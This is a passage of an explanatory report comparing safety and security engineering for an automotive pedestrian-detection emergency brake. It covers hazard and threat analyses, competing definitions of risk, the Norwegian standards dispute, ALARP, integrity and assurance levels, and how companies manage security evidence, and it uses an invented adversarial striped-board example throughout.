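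It also causes trouble in practice. In a HARA, "the car does not brake" combined with the driving situation "a pedestrian is crossing" gives a hazardous event that engineers can assess. "Somebody alters the weights" combined with "a pedestrian is crossing" gives nothing useful, because the attacker did it days earlier, perhaps while the car was parked. The woman's injury would also be listed twice, once under the attacker and once under the failure to brake. The attack path would be left out, since a HARA has no place for it, and the security team needs that path to decide where to add protection.

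It is better to call a threat a cause of a hazard. This keeps the events in the right order and fits the wording of ISO/SAE 21434, which describes a threat scenario as a "potential cause". It is also close to Leveson's own method. In an analysis of an aircraft's wheel brakes, Leveson first lists ordinary reasons why the brakes might not engage, such as a failed speed sensor, and then asks how an adversary could cause the same failure, for instance by faking the sensor's signal. For the emergency brake, altered weights would be listed as a cause alongside a dirty lens and a faulty radar.

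This translation loses the attacker's purpose. Dirt blocks one camera at a time, whereas altered weights can reach every car on the same night, but the hazard list records both as "the car does not brake". An attacker can also remove the protection that would have caught the failure. Someone who can replace the detector's weights can probably also replace those of the second network, in SMIRK's safety cage, so an engineer who treats the two failures as independent will underestimate the chance that both fail.

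Threats also do not always lead to hazards. A rival who copies the weights from the manufacturer's server does not affect how well any car brakes. Sometimes protection against a hazard creates a security weakness, as when the luxury car's rollover feature let thieves in. An engineer who thinks of threats only as causes of hazards has no reason to look for such weaknesses.

The remaining translation treats a hazard as a damage scenario. Both are bad things that an analysis starts from, and the two teams may write nearly the same sentence on their lists. But a damage scenario is a consequence that affects a road user, while a hazard exists before anyone is hurt. Between the hazard and the harm, the driver might brake, or the woman might jump back. Safety engineers do a good deal of work on this stage, for example by adding a warning that gives the driver time to react. An engineer who records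 a hazard as a consequence has nowhere to record how the harm might be avoided. ISO/IEC Guide 51 has two further terms for this stage, "hazardous situation" for people's exposure to a hazard and "hazardous event" for an event that can cause harm.

Security engineers have trouble with this boundary too. In its glossary entry *Damage Scenario*, the software company itemis describes a damage scenario as the answer to the question "what would be bad?" Its example is manipulation of the braking function, which a safety engineer would probably call a hazard, or a cause of one. The headlamp example in the standard's annex includes both the lamps going out at night and the car hitting a tree in one damage scenario. Ruddle, Devaraj and Martin (2023) address a related problem in *Improving the identification of damage and threat scenarios in ISO/SAE 21434*. They propose ways to distinguish damage scenarios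 more clearly from threat scenarios, because the standard's approach does not always suit particular applications.

The closest equivalent of a damage scenario in a HARA is a hazardous event together with the injury that follows, but this applies only to damage scenarios in which somebody gets hurt.

### Why security counts more things as harm

Suppose the attacker makes a car brake for no reason in slow traffic, and the only result is a dented bumper. The dent is not harm under ISO 26262, because nobody is injured, but it is harm under Guide 51, because property is damaged. It is also a damage scenario under ISO/SAE 21434, because the owner has to pay for the repair and the standard counts a vehicle's owner as a road user.

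In a TARA, engineers also rate damage to finances, operation and privacy, so the security team's list for the emergency brake includes several items that a HARA would leave out. An attacker might disable the brake and demand money to restore it. Repeated ghost braking might annoy owners so much that they switch the system off. Somebody might steal the images that cars send back for retraining, which may show faces and number plates.

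The security standards disagree about whose losses count. In ISO/SAE 21434 the damage has to affect a road user, which excludes the manufacturer. If a rival copies the detector's weights, the manufacturer loses money and perhaps some reputation, but nobody on the road is worse off. The standard's scope also excludes servers outside the vehicle, although engineers may take them into account. The same theft counts under ISO/IEC 27005, which includes harm to an organisation in its definition of a threat. The manufacturer's IT department might therefore record the theft while the team that writes the TARA does not.

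Security probably came to count more things as harm because it set out to protect secrets. Peters, for example, warned about illegal reading because it could expose them. Reading a file injures nobody, so a definition of harm that required injury would have excluded much of security's work. ISO/IEC 27005 goes further and ties consequences to an organisation's objectives, which can be almost anything, so almost any setback can count as harm.

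Safety engineers don't have to define harm narrowly, however. Leveson lets a system's stakeholders decide what counts as a loss, and gives failed missions and damaged reputations as examples. In *Definitions and Terminology*, harm includes "any other loss of worth" that regulators or stakeholders consider bad. Firesmith complained in 2003 that definitions of safety covering only people were incomplete, and urged engineers to consider every kind of asset, "not just the most popular type". The narrow definition in ISO 26262 is a choice, and its obvious advantage is that it keeps everyone's attention on injuries.

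The disadvantage is that a loss of one kind can lead to a loss of another. Someone who has copied the detector's weights can privately test images on them until they find a pattern that makes the detector overlook a person. The safety team does not list the theft, because the theft itself injures nobody. If a security team lists it, they may classify it as a loss of trade secrets and rate its financial impact but not its safety impact.

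## Why do the two disciplines measure and accept risk differently?

By "risk" a safety engineer usually means how much harm to expect, given how often things go wrong and how badly. A security engineer may mean the chance that a particular attack succeeds, or simply a bad thing that could happen. If the safety team tells the manufacturer's managers that the risk of a missed pedestrian is low, and the security team tells them that the risk of altered weights is high, the managers will probably spend the money on the weights, even though the two teams may have measured different things.

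### Definitions of risk

IEC 61508 defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. IEC 62443, a family of security standards for industrial control systems, defines it as an "expectation of loss", but expresses that expectation as the probability that a given threat exploits a given vulnerability with a given consequence. A committee trying to harmonise the two fields put both definitions in a 2017 draft. Ladkin posted them to the system-safety mailing list, and Tockey (2017) replied the same day in *Confusion over Risk, Yet Again*.

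The committee thought the definitions differed because safety engineers always deal with harm, whereas security engineers may not know what the consequence of an incident will be. Ladkin replied that the committee had missed a more basic difference in units. A probability is a number between 0 and 1 and has no units, but probability "combined with" severity usually means probability multiplied by severity, which is measured in injuries, deaths or money. If both teams report a risk of 0.3, but the safety team means injuries per year and the security team means the chance of a break-in, nobody can say which risk is larger.

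Many people in cybersecurity use "risk" in a third sense, to mean a circumstance or event that could do damage. Ladkin found this usual meaning of theirs in a 2016 EU directive on network security. An engineer can count such risks ("we found twelve risks in the update channel") but can't multiply them by anything. The IEC's guide for authors of security standards still defines risk as "probability combined with severity", so Ladkin concluded that "cybersecurity risk" in IEC standards means something quite different from what most people in cybersecurity mean by it.

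Tockey suggested using "risk" for the possibility of something unwanted and "exposure" for the figure that combines its probability and severity. This would work well enough if "exposure" didn't already mean something else in a HARA.

### Expected harm and the attacker's choice

*Definitions and Terminology* traces the safety engineer's notion to a paper that Abraham de Moivre published in 1711, and defines risk as the expected value of the severity of harm. If a system can go wrong in n ways, and each way i has a probability pᵢ and does an amount of harm sᵢ, the expected harm is:

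**R = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ**

For frequent events, p can be the average number per year. The formula has two well-known weaknesses. First, it adds together harms that people may want to keep separate, such as deaths and property damage. *Definitions and Terminology* therefore allows risk to be a list, with one entry for each type of harm. Second, R is an average, so a hundred small accidents and one disaster can give the same value.

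An attacker doesn't pick from the n ways at random. Let a be an attack, d the defences the engineers have chosen, and L(a, d) the loss that follows. An attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible will choose the attack with the largest loss, so the engineers should choose the defences that make this largest loss as small as they can:

**choose d to minimise: max over a of L(a, d)**

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) calls this a minimax game and contrasts it with the ordinary way of reducing accidents, which is to minimise the average loss over a fixed distribution of cases. The minimax formula contains no probabilities and depends only on the worst attack, whereas every term in R counts. If engineers fix nine weaknesses out of ten, R may fall by a lot, but an attacker who knows about the tenth can do as much damage as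 before.

However, few attackers want to do the most damage possible. A thief wants the car, and an extortionist wants to be paid. They choose the attack that gains them the most after accounting for the money and effort it takes and the risk of getting caught, and the loss to everyone else is a by-product. The maximum in the formula is therefore only an upper limit, and engineers need to know something about the attacker's aims to estimate the real loss more closely.

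The formula for R is awkward to apply to attacks, as Menon and Vidalis explain in *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, because multiplying likelihood by consequence assumes that the two are independent. That is reasonable for a solder joint, which is no more likely to crack when the car has more people in it. But a more valuable target attracts more attackers, so for attacks p tends to rise with s. For attacks, p also changes with the time of day, the release of a patch, and whether the weakness is public knowledge. Past data are therefore a poorer guide to attacks than to failures of worn-out parts.

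### What a HARA and a TARA rate

In the car industry's two analyses, engineers choose from a few grades instead of calculating either formula. Each analysis leaves out a probability that an outsider might expect to find.

In a HARA, engineers rate three things about each hazardous event. Severity is how badly people would be hurt. Exposure is how often, or for how much of the time, the car is in a driving situation where the malfunction would matter. Controllability is how likely it is that the driver or somebody else involved could still prevent the harm. None of the three is the probability that the brake malfunctions. The engineers use the ratings to find the ASIL, which determines how hard they must work to make a malfunction rare.

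In a TARA, engineers rate an attack's impact, meaning how bad the damage would be, and its feasibility, meaning how easy it would be to carry out. They can judge feasibility by, for example, the time, skill, inside knowledge and equipment the attack needs. The feasibility rating doesn't measure how likely anyone is to try the attack, so an easy attack that profits nobody can get the same rating as one that thieves carry out regularly.

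Exposure and feasibility behave very differently, although each stands roughly where a probability would in the formula for R. If a malfunction matters only in a rare driving situation, the exposure rating falls and the ASIL may fall with it. An attacker, however, can wait for that situation or create it. The same problem arises when engineers rate the weaknesses of neural networks, as Pavlitska and colleagues have done.

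### The same pattern by chance and on purpose

The numbers in this example are invented. A manufacturer has 100,000 cars on the road with the emergency brake, and each makes two trips a day. On one trip in a thousand, a pedestrian steps out in front of the car. The detector has an undiscovered flaw. It fails to detect a pedestrian who has a certain pattern of diagonal stripes behind them. These stripes are behind one in a thousand of the pedestrians who step out, so the detector misses a pedestrian because of them on one trip in a million.

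Now someone who has discovered the flaw paints the pattern on a large board and sets it up behind a crossing on a busy road. Each day, 2,000 of the manufacturer's cars pass the board.

| Invented figures | By chance, across the fleet | With the board in place |
|---|---|---|
| Trips or passes per day | 200,000 | 2,000 |
| A pedestrian steps out | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The stripes are behind the pedestrian | 1 in 1,000 | Every time |
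| The detector then misses the pedestrian | Every time | Every time |
| Missed pedestrians | 73 a year | 2 a day |

If drivers brake in time in nine out of ten cases, cars across the whole fleet hit about seven people a year because of misses that happen by chance. At the board, a car hits someone every five days on average. The board causes as many misses in 37 days as the fleet has by chance in a year.

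If the security team had used the safety team's figure of one in a million, it would have predicted one miss every 500 days at 2,000 passes a day. The true rate is a thousand times higher, although the detector is the same in both columns. The safety team's figure is the product of three numbers, one of which is how often stripes appear behind people on ordinary roads. The person with the paint has raised that number from one in a thousand to one. A more careful attacker could also change the number above it by choosing a crossing outside a school.

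Qi and colleagues argue more generally that an attacker who controls the route to a failure may trigger it every time, even if it would happen by accident only once in a million times. The security team can use the conditional figure in the fourth row of the safety team's work, which is the chance of a miss once the stripes are there. This figure is a property of the detector, and a test report that gives only the overall rate does not show it. The miss rate in SMIRK's requirements is an overall rate, because it depends on which images the testers used.

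Driving more test miles would not help much either. After another billion ordinary trips, the safety team would know the one-in-a-million figure more precisely, but no more about how many boards people will paint. There could be fifty in a week if somebody posts the pattern online.

The two teams can also disagree about whether a repair has worked. Suppose the machine-learning team retrains the detector on images with varied stripes and dirt added, and chance misses fall from 73 a year to 40. A week later, an attacker finds a new pattern that still works. According to Qi and colleagues, security researchers largely write off a defence once a single attack gets past it. Yet a defence that attackers can bypass may still prevent accidents, and this one would leave 33 fewer pedestrians a year undetected. An organisation that considers only determined attackers might discard this inexpensive measure,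 while one that considers only averages might announce that it had nearly halved the problem even though attackers can still defeat the detector.

### The Norwegian dispute

In the example, we still don't know how likely anyone is to put up a board. Norwegian officials and researchers have argued about whether such a question has a useful answer, and for some years two national standards gave incompatible definitions of risk.

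The 2008 edition of NS 5814 defined risk as an "expression for the combination of likelihood and consequences of an unwanted event", which is close to the definition in IEC 61508. In 2010 the national security authority, the police security service and the police directorate published a guide to protection against terrorism that instead defined risk in terms of value, threat and vulnerability. A working group turned this approach into a series of standards for deliberate acts, with NS 5830 on terminology in 2012 and two more, on risk management and risk analysis, in 2014. The series defined security risk in terms of how the threats that an asset faces relate to its weakness against them. The working group deliberately left out the likelihood of an attack.

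The argument, which was partly about whether people could speak of probability in security at all, reached the business newspaper *Dagens Næringsliv* in late 2014. Heyerdahl (2022), in *Risk assessment without the risk?*, notes that Norwegian has one word, *sannsynlighet*, for both "probability" and "likelihood", and that it covers numbers as well as judgements in words. As a result, an expert who objected only to calculated probabilities could easily seem to be objecting to any opinion about what was likely.

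The defence estates agency, which assessed the security of military and government buildings, was using both approaches and asked the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI) to compare them. For *Tilnærminger til risikovurderinger for tilsiktede uønskede handlinger*, Busmundrud, Maal and colleagues (2015) studied standards and guides from several countries and interviewed nine people from different sides of the dispute. They found that the agency's two methods had much in common. Even the one based on NS 5814 did not use frequencies. The analysts judged whether anyone had the intention and capacity to attack, then estimated likelihood separately.

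Busmundrud and colleagues concluded that an estimate of likelihood based on what the analysts know is "necessary and inevitable", even for people who follow the standard that omits it. They also thought NS 5814 had the broader scientific basis. But they found no agreed best practice in Norway or abroad, and they criticised how both methods presented results. A risk matrix can look more accurate than it is, and a triangle labelled value, threat and vulnerability shows managers only which factors the analysts considered. The researchers had no room to test the guides in practice, so their review does not show which method leads to better decisions.

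In 2017, three Norwegian risk researchers, Amundrud, Aven and Flage, tried to reconcile the definitions. They thought the disagreement came largely from a misunderstanding about probability. Security experts who rejected probability usually took it to mean a frequency, the fraction of times an event would happen if the same situation were repeated forever. This makes little sense for a terrorist attack, and the researchers agreed that it should not be used there. But a probability can also express a degree of belief. An analyst who puts the probability of an attack at 0.1 is then as uncertain about it as about drawing a particular ball at random from an urn of ten. In the researchers' experience, very few security experts knew of this interpretation.

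One proposal defines risk as the consequences of an activity together with the uncertainty about them. The definition refers to uncertainty rather than probability, which should make it acceptable to both disciplines. The three security factors fit into this definition. Value is part of the consequences, because a consequence matters only if it affects something people value. A threat is an event, or a source of events, that may or may not materialise. Vulnerability is the consequences and the uncertainty about them, given that the threat has materialised.

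In one of their examples, a man called John walks under a boulder on a ledge. The boulder may fall by itself, or somebody may push it. The possible push gives the analyst one more source of risk to consider, but John's vulnerability to a falling boulder can be described in the same way in both cases. The figures for the striped board divide similarly into vulnerability, which covers what happens once the stripes are there, and threat, which covers how they got there.

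Amundrud, Aven and Flage also separated risk itself from an analyst's description of it. The description should list the threats and consequences the analyst has thought of, a measure of uncertainty, and the knowledge behind that measure. Two analysts might both give an attack a 10% probability, one after months of good intelligence and the other after a guess, so each should also rate how strong the supporting knowledge is. If that knowledge doesn't justify a single number, the analyst can give a range. They cite an analysis of art theft that gave a probability that burglars would attempt a theft, a conditional probability that they would take particular valuable works, and probabilities for the size of the loss. It also included a judgement of how strong the knowledge behind these probabilities was.

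The scheme successfully translates between the two standards, and it shows that the three-factor definition always involved uncertainty without mentioning it. It helps less in practice, because the measure of uncertainty can be a number, a range or a discussion of attackers' intentions. A safety team and a security team could both follow the scheme and still give their managers results that nobody can compare.

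Norwegian practice has since moved partly in this direction. *On the Application of the Safety-II Concept in a Security Context*, from 2019, also added uncertainty to a model built on threat, value and vulnerability. Standards Norway has replaced *NS 5814:2008* with a 2021 edition, corrected in 2023. Sandberg and Lenes (2024) report in *En studie om hvordan virksomheter i kraftforsyningen forstår risikovurderinger* that the new edition defines risk as uncertainty about whether an unwanted event will happen and what consequences it may have. The energy regulator NVE based its guide for power companies, *Veiledning for risikovurdering av IT og OT* (2024), on this edition. The guide covers accidents and deliberate acts in one procedure, and adds that people often express the uncertainty as a probability.

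The older model is still in use. Endregard's talk on the armed forces' digital systems, *Hva gjør en risikovurdering for tilsiktede handlinger god?* (2024), still drew risk as a triangle of value, threat and vulnerability, though it also recommended analysing uncertainty. The wording of a standard affects only those who use it. Sandberg and Lenes surveyed 109 power supply companies, and of the 83 that replied, more than half did not use standards in their risk assessments.

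### The case for and against putting probabilities on attacks

The practical argument for probabilities is that nobody can defend against everything. The manufacturer of the emergency brake could spend its security budget on the update channel, the diagnostic socket or a search for patterns like the stripes. Whichever it puts first, it is judging what attackers are likely to do. If the security team writes that judgement down, others can question it. Britain's official terrorism threat levels, from "low" to "critical", are judgements of this sort, each defined by a verbal description of how likely an attack is.

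Leaving probability out also systematically inflates unlikely risks, so a far-fetched attack with terrible consequences can outrank a routine one. Heyerdahl calls probability a moderating factor because it makes unlikely futures smaller risks than likely ones. There are even decent statistics for some attacks. Insurers, for example, know roughly how often people steal cars.

The strongest argument against estimating the likelihood of attacks is that attackers react. If the manufacturer decides that attacks through Bluetooth are the most likely and closes that route, attackers will turn to another, and the estimates for all the routes will be out of date. Corrosion in a radar doesn't adapt to the maintenance schedule. Endregard lists adversaries who adapt among the main difficulties, along with scarce historical data and the very large number of possible attacks.

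A number can also make a risk seem better understood than it is. A manager who reads "2% a year" in a report may not ask whether it came from records or from a guess, and may multiply it by the average harm expected from an attack. Amundrud, Aven and Flage warn that the product can mislead even more, because "a terrorist attack" may hurt a handful of people or thousands, and a single average describes neither case. Some security experts accept that a probability can be a degree of belief, but think it adds nothing once analysts have assessed the potential attackers, their aims and their capabilities.

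This last objection is the weakest, because an assessment of what somebody intends is already uncertain, and the analysts have to say how uncertain. The objection that attackers react is much harder to answer. It limits what probabilities can be used for, though it doesn't rule them out. A rough range, with a note on how little evidence supports it, can help a manager decide whether to protect the update channel or look for stripes this year. The same range should not go into the formula for R beside a failure rate measured on a test bench, because a reader of the total could no longer tell which part was measured. For the detector itself, the security team often doesn't need the probability of an attack. It can ask what would happen if someone did put up the board, and whether the manufacturer could accept the consequences.

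### How much risk is acceptable?

Safety engineers in Britain work under a legal principle called ALARP, or "as low as reasonably practicable". An organisation must keep adding measures to reduce the risk until it can show that the next one would cost far too much for its benefit. The Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, also uses rough limits. It normally regards a yearly chance of death as intolerable above 1 in 1,000 for workers or 1 in 10,000 for the public, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. ALARP matters most between these limits. For comparison, *Definitions and Terminology* puts the chance of dying on German roads at about 1 in 15,000 a year, though its figures are now some years old.

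Cars have numerical targets too. For ASIL D, its strictest grade, ISO 26262 suggests fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure per hundred million hours of operation. The detector's blindness to stripes is not a random hardware failure, so this target does not cover it, even when no attacker is involved.

Security engineers have nothing quite like ALARP. Menon and Vidalis write that the rules for operators of essential services require "appropriate and proportionate" measures, and that within the law each organisation follows its own risk appetite, the amount of risk it is willing to take. In their table of differences, though, they state that security rules contain no explicit requirement of proportionality. Under ALARP an organisation must justify leaving a measure out, whereas a security team working to a risk appetite more often has to justify putting one in.

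Threats that keep changing make it hard to apply ALARP to attacks. In the invented example, the cars hit about seven people each year because of chance misses. A better camera that halved this would spare three or four people a year for as long as the cars last, and the manufacturer can compare that with the price. A filter that recognises the striped board is harder to value, because it may protect people for ten years or only for the week it takes an attacker to find another pattern. So a security team tends to ask for a continuing budget to watch for new attacks and respond to them, while a safety team can more easily argue for a single purchase.

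The acceptable level of risk can also change while the system stays the same. Endregard defines security as adequate when critical assets are protected well enough against current threats for the total risk to be acceptable, and adds that what is adequate depends on money, political will and whether the country is at peace or at war. A safety engineer would be uneasy if a smaller budget raised the tolerable number of brake failures.

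Heyerdahl found a related tension among Norwegian security professionals. They are supposed to treat threats as risks, which means ranking them and accepting some. They are also supposed to create security, and where people have little tolerance for any incident, accepting a risk looks like failing to do their job.

It also matters who bears the risk. A company that accepts the possible theft of its trade secrets is risking its own money, so its risk appetite is a sensible guide. It can also share the risk by buying insurance. The people at the crossing have not agreed to the risk, and insurance does not prevent the car from hitting them. Yet a TARA can contain both kinds of loss, and it records the decision to retain a risk in the same way for both. If the security team judges the striped board too unlikely to justify a filter, it may be applying the company's risk appetite to a danger that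 the safety team would have had to reduce as far as reasonably practicable.

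## What counts as assurance in each discipline?

Once a manufacturer has decided how much risk it can accept, somebody has to show that the car stays within that limit. Both disciplines call this assurance, meaning justified confidence that a system has a stated property. Safety engineers get most of their confidence from how carefully people built and checked the system before release. Security engineers value careful development too, but they want someone to have tried to break in, and they expect to repeat that test.

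### Integrity levels and safety cases

In IEC 61508, a safety integrity level (SIL) is a requirement on one safety function, such as braking when somebody is in the way. For random hardware failures, the SIL sets a numerical reliability target. For software, the standard uses a substitute called systematic capability (Ladkin, 2019, *IEC TR 63069*). Software that serves a SIL 3 function needs systematic capability 3.

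Developers achieve systematic capability by following tables. Each table lists techniques for one stage of development and marks them as "not recommended", "recommended" or "highly recommended" for each safety integrity level (SIL). The table for software architecture has 28 entries. A developer can leave out a recommended technique, but has to explain why to an assessor. Ladkin writes that, taken literally, systematic capability 3 means only that the developer can produce nearly 60 pieces of documentation and persuade an assessor that it followed the tables.

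Ladkin thinks the tables do some good, because programmers have to learn techniques that many computer science degrees leave out. But following the tables is only loosely linked to producing good software. Ladkin imagines a company that follows them to develop industrial network switches, then points to a real security advisory about switches that certain inputs could permanently disable. Computer scientists knew how to prevent that kind of flaw in the 1960s. Ladkin prefers mathematical methods that can rule it out.

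Voting on the third edition of IEC 61508 closed in November 2026, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Genorma's catalogue entry *IEC 61508-1 ED3* lists new requirements on the independence of people who do assurance work, and a clearer distinction between the safety integrity level (SIL) a function needs and the systematic capability its software has achieved.

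The tables cover how developers worked, and the safety case connects that work to the product. It starts from a top claim, such as that the emergency brake is acceptably safe, and divides it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for a test report or an analysis to support. *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (Mohamad, 2021) quotes a standard definition in which the argument must be "reasoned and compelling" and covers a defined application in a defined environment. Driving at night is outside the environment defined for SMIRK, so its safety case provides no assurance about it.

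### Evaluations, break-ins and audits

The best-known formal scheme in security is the Common Criteria, which a group of governments maintains jointly with ISO and the IEC. A document called the security target lists what the product is supposed to protect and how. Evaluators examine the product against this document at one of seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs). Common Criteria (2022) defines the levels roughly as follows.

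| Level | What the evaluators add at this level | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | The product as sold, its manuals and a search for publicly known weaknesses | No strength specified |
| EAL2 | A basic design description and the developer's own test results | Basic |
| EAL3 | Fuller test coverage and controls on the development environment | Basic |
| EAL4 | A modular design and part of the implementation, such as source code | Enhanced-basic |
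| EAL5 | Design descriptions in a semi-formal notation | Moderate |
| EAL6 | A mathematical model of selected security policies | High |
| EAL7 | A formal specification and a formal high-level design | High |

EAL4 is the highest Common Criteria assurance level that a company can probably afford for an existing product line. *Common Criteria Evaluations*, a set of lecture slides, estimates that it costs $300,000 to $750,000 and takes one to two years, though the prices may be out of date.

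Most security evidence is less formal. In a penetration test, testers try to break into a system at its owner's request. In a management-system audit, usually against ISO/IEC 27001, an auditor examines how an organisation runs its security, including how it controls access and responds to incidents. The audit covers the organisation more than any one product. Security engineers also treat a record of finding and fixing vulnerabilities after release as evidence. None of the seven Evaluation Assurance Levels in the Common Criteria requires a procedure for fixing flaws, although developers often add one to the evaluation.

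### What a SIL and an EAL claim

A SIL specifies how dependable a function has to be, whereas an EAL describes how thoroughly evaluators examined a product. A higher EAL adds no protection by itself. If the security target for a car's control computer leaves out the Bluetooth link, even an EAL7 certificate provides no assurance about Bluetooth. According to *Common Criteria Evaluations*, a certificate means that the evaluators worked carefully and in good faith, "not that the product is suitable or secure".

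Systematic capability is a closer match for an EAL, because both describe the care that people took. But EAL evaluators also test the product against an attacker of a certain strength, and the tables in IEC 61508 have no equivalent.

People still try to convert one scale into another. Suppose the safety team requires systematic capability 3 for the program that checks the signature on each update, because the brake depends on it. The security team has bought a program with "security level 3", a grade for resistance to attack from the industrial standard IEC 62443, but the program's developer never produced the documents that IEC 61508 requires. The easiest response is to declare the two levels equivalent, and Ladkin reports having to deal with this claim at least four times in a few years. Even scales used within safety don't convert to one another. Ladkin (2016), in *Rethinking Safety and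 Security/11 PCB Layout Myths*, objects to an article that equated the car industry's ASILs with the levels used in avionics, which grade how critical a component is.

### Two senses of "integrity"

The word "integrity" is also confusing because the two disciplines define it differently. In safety, it is the "probability of a safety-related system satisfactorily performing the required safety functions" under stated conditions and within a stated time, according to an older wording that Johnson reproduces in *IEC 61508 (Definitions)*. In security, it means that nobody has altered something without authorisation.

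When a safety team writes "We have verified the integrity of the new detector," they mean that it finds pedestrians as reliably as required, whereas a security team would mean that the weights in the car are the ones the manufacturer released.

Either statement can be true while the other is false. If a manufacturer signs and ships a badly trained detector that misses children, the brake is dangerous even though the weights are unaltered. If an intruder changes a few weights too slightly to affect any detection, the brake is as dependable as before but has lost its integrity in the security sense.

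### Openness and secrecy

Safety engineers generally want others to read their arguments, since a reader may notice a mistake, while security engineers often have good reason to restrict who reads theirs. *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* (Johnson and Kelly, 2019) lists this among the main differences in philosophy and warns that a transparent safety argument can give attackers "a clear blueprint of system weaknesses". The paper proposes a Safety-Security Assurance Framework for linking the two kinds of work.

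A good safety case for the emergency brake would report how often the detector misses people at each distance, in each kind of clothing and against each background. An assessor needs those figures, but so does an attacker deciding where to put up a striped board. SMIRK's makers could publish nearly everything because the system runs only in a simulator.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. An attacker can buy a car and experiment on it, so withholding the figures may only delay an attack. And if the security team hides a weakness from the safety team as well as from outsiders, the safety case may depend on an assumption that some people in the company know is false.

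The problem gets worse when the secrets belong to a supplier. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (Mohamad, 2023) suggests that a supplier could put the confidential part of its argument in a "black box" and attach a description. The carmaker would then know that the evidence exists and what it is meant to support, but would still have to trust the supplier or an outside assessor that the evidence is good.

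### Evidence that expires

Safety evidence becomes outdated when somebody changes the product or uses it in new conditions. A fatigue test on a bracket doesn't become less valid because a stranger has read about it. Security evidence can lose its value in just this way, as Ladkin shows in *The Notion of Security Risk* by following one weakness through five levels:

1. nobody knows about the weakness;
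2. somebody knows about it, but there is no known way to exploit it;
3. a working exploit exists;
4. there is also a way to get the exploit into the system;
5. the exploit is in place, ready to run.

The system can stay the same throughout, but Ladkin argues that the chance of harm is enormously higher once an exploit exists. An attack that only presents the system with an unusual input, such as the striped board, needs no installation, so level 3 is the highest it has to reach. An attack that alters the weights has to go through all five levels, which gives the security team more opportunities to stop it.

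Expired security evidence can also invalidate a safety analysis, much as the striped board invalidated the detector's miss rate. Ladkin's example is a device that cuts off a building's electricity when current leaks. Engineers accept the risk because they expect the device to malfunction once a year, but an intruder who can reprogram it could make it malfunction every day.

Common Criteria distinguishes assurance at the end of an evaluation from the maintenance of that assurance in use. Maintaining it is difficult because, as Johnson and Kelly point out, several major security patches may come out in less time than engineers need to redo an analysis. Mohamad argues that security assurance cases, the security counterpart of safety cases, need to be living documents more than safety cases do. Yet in a literature review, Mohamad found no tool that linked such a case to, for example, an intrusion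 detector so that an alarm would update the evidence.

### How six companies handle security evidence

The most direct study of how companies manage security evidence is *Managing Security Evidence in Safety-Critical Organizations* by Mohamad, Steghöfer and colleagues (2024). They interviewed twelve practitioners at six European companies, four in the car industry and two in medical technology, in seven two-hour sessions with one to three participants each. They transcribed the sessions, let the participants correct the transcripts, and sorted the statements by theme.

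All six companies counted test reports as evidence, such as those from penetration tests and code reviews. Several also counted risk analyses, written policies or staff training, and one counted background checks on employees. A truck manufacturer audited its suppliers, asked whether they had ISO/IEC 27001 certification and analysed risks with their developers.

According to the researchers, the companies managed this material poorly. Individual teams managed their own evidence, and no company had a framework for the whole organisation. People often produced useful documents without recognising them as evidence. The companies had no firm process for checking whether evidence was good enough, so they relied heavily on trust in whoever had produced it. A safety assessor working from the tables in IEC 61508 would find that odd, although Ladkin suspects that quality in safety work also depends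 largely on social processes that nobody can standardise.

Both clashes of practice came up in the interviews. Only two companies kept their evidence in a central store. A participant at the truck manufacturer said one reason not to do so was that proof of a system's security is "attractive material for attackers". The same company also raised the question of how secure a vehicle would be at the end of its 15 to 20 year life.

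Limited evidence suggests that security engineers can reuse safety practice. Participants in two interviews thought that knowledge could transfer from safety, and one company already kept security evidence in a tool designed for functional safety. Mohamad and colleagues compared their list with an earlier classification of safety evidence and found many of the same types, including code, test results and analyses. They suggest that the two fields could share a classification, but warn that security evidence changes more over a product's life. Methods of filing and tracing documents therefore seem likely to transfer well, but the habit of treating a finished test report as settled does not.

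The study is small, and the researchers describe it as exploratory. They chose companies from their own contacts, and many others they approached had nobody working on the subject, so the six companies studied may well be ahead of the average. Half the participants had five years of security experience or less. None had a job title in safety, so the study compares the two disciplines only from the security side.

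Research on security assurance cases offers companies limited help. Mohamad reviewed 51 studies and found that 36 tested their proposals in some way, but in 31 of those, the people who made the proposal also did the testing. Mohamad's doctoral thesis, which appeared online in January 2025, adds a case study at a large maker of medical devices. The case study identified 17 uses for a security assurance case and linked the assurance case to safety by using information from the company's risk assessment matrix. The thesis repeats the advice to borrow from safety with care. No repeat of the six-company interviews appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026.

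### What the evidence can show about a learned component

The methods described so far were developed for parts that people specify and program. Each can still help with the brake's pedestrian detector, though often with the things around it rather than the detector itself.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Development to an integrity level | Programmers took care over the code that runs the network | Which pedestrians the weights cause it to miss |
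| Tests on images kept out of training | The miss rate on scenes like those in the test | The miss rate when somebody arranges the scene |
| Common Criteria evaluation of the update software | The signature check resists an attacker of a stated strength | Whether the signed weights are any good |
| Penetration test with painted patterns | A harmful pattern exists, if the testers find one | Whether one exists, if they don't |
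| ISO/IEC 27001 audit | The manufacturer controls who can change the images and weights | Whether an authorised person labelled the images correctly |

From EAL4 upwards, an evaluation includes examining the implementation, which works much better for the signature check than for the detector. An evaluator can find a mistake in the check by reading its source code, but nobody can find one in the detector by reading its weights. EAL7, the highest level, is even harder for the detector to reach, because Common Criteria limits that level's practical use to products with narrow security functions that suit extensive formal analysis.

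The strongest evidence for the detector itself is therefore a set of test results, which can become invalid even without an attacker. Retraining can change any of the weights, so results for the old version may not hold for the new one. Suppose a penetration tester finds the striped pattern and the machine-learning team retrains the detector to cope with it. The security team will want to send out the new weights within days. The safety team has to repeat its tests first, because a detector that has learned to ignore stripes may have become worse at recognising children. Until it finishes, the cars on the road still have the old weights, and anyone who knows the pattern can use it against them.

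## How are standards committees and regulators divided?

Different groups wrote the safety rules and the security rules that the manufacturer has to satisfy before it can send new weights to the cars. National standards bodies send experts to the committees that write international standards. Each committee covers a limited subject, and its members define the terms in its documents. Much of the confusion over words such as "risk" and "integrity" probably started in these committees.

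### Who writes which standard

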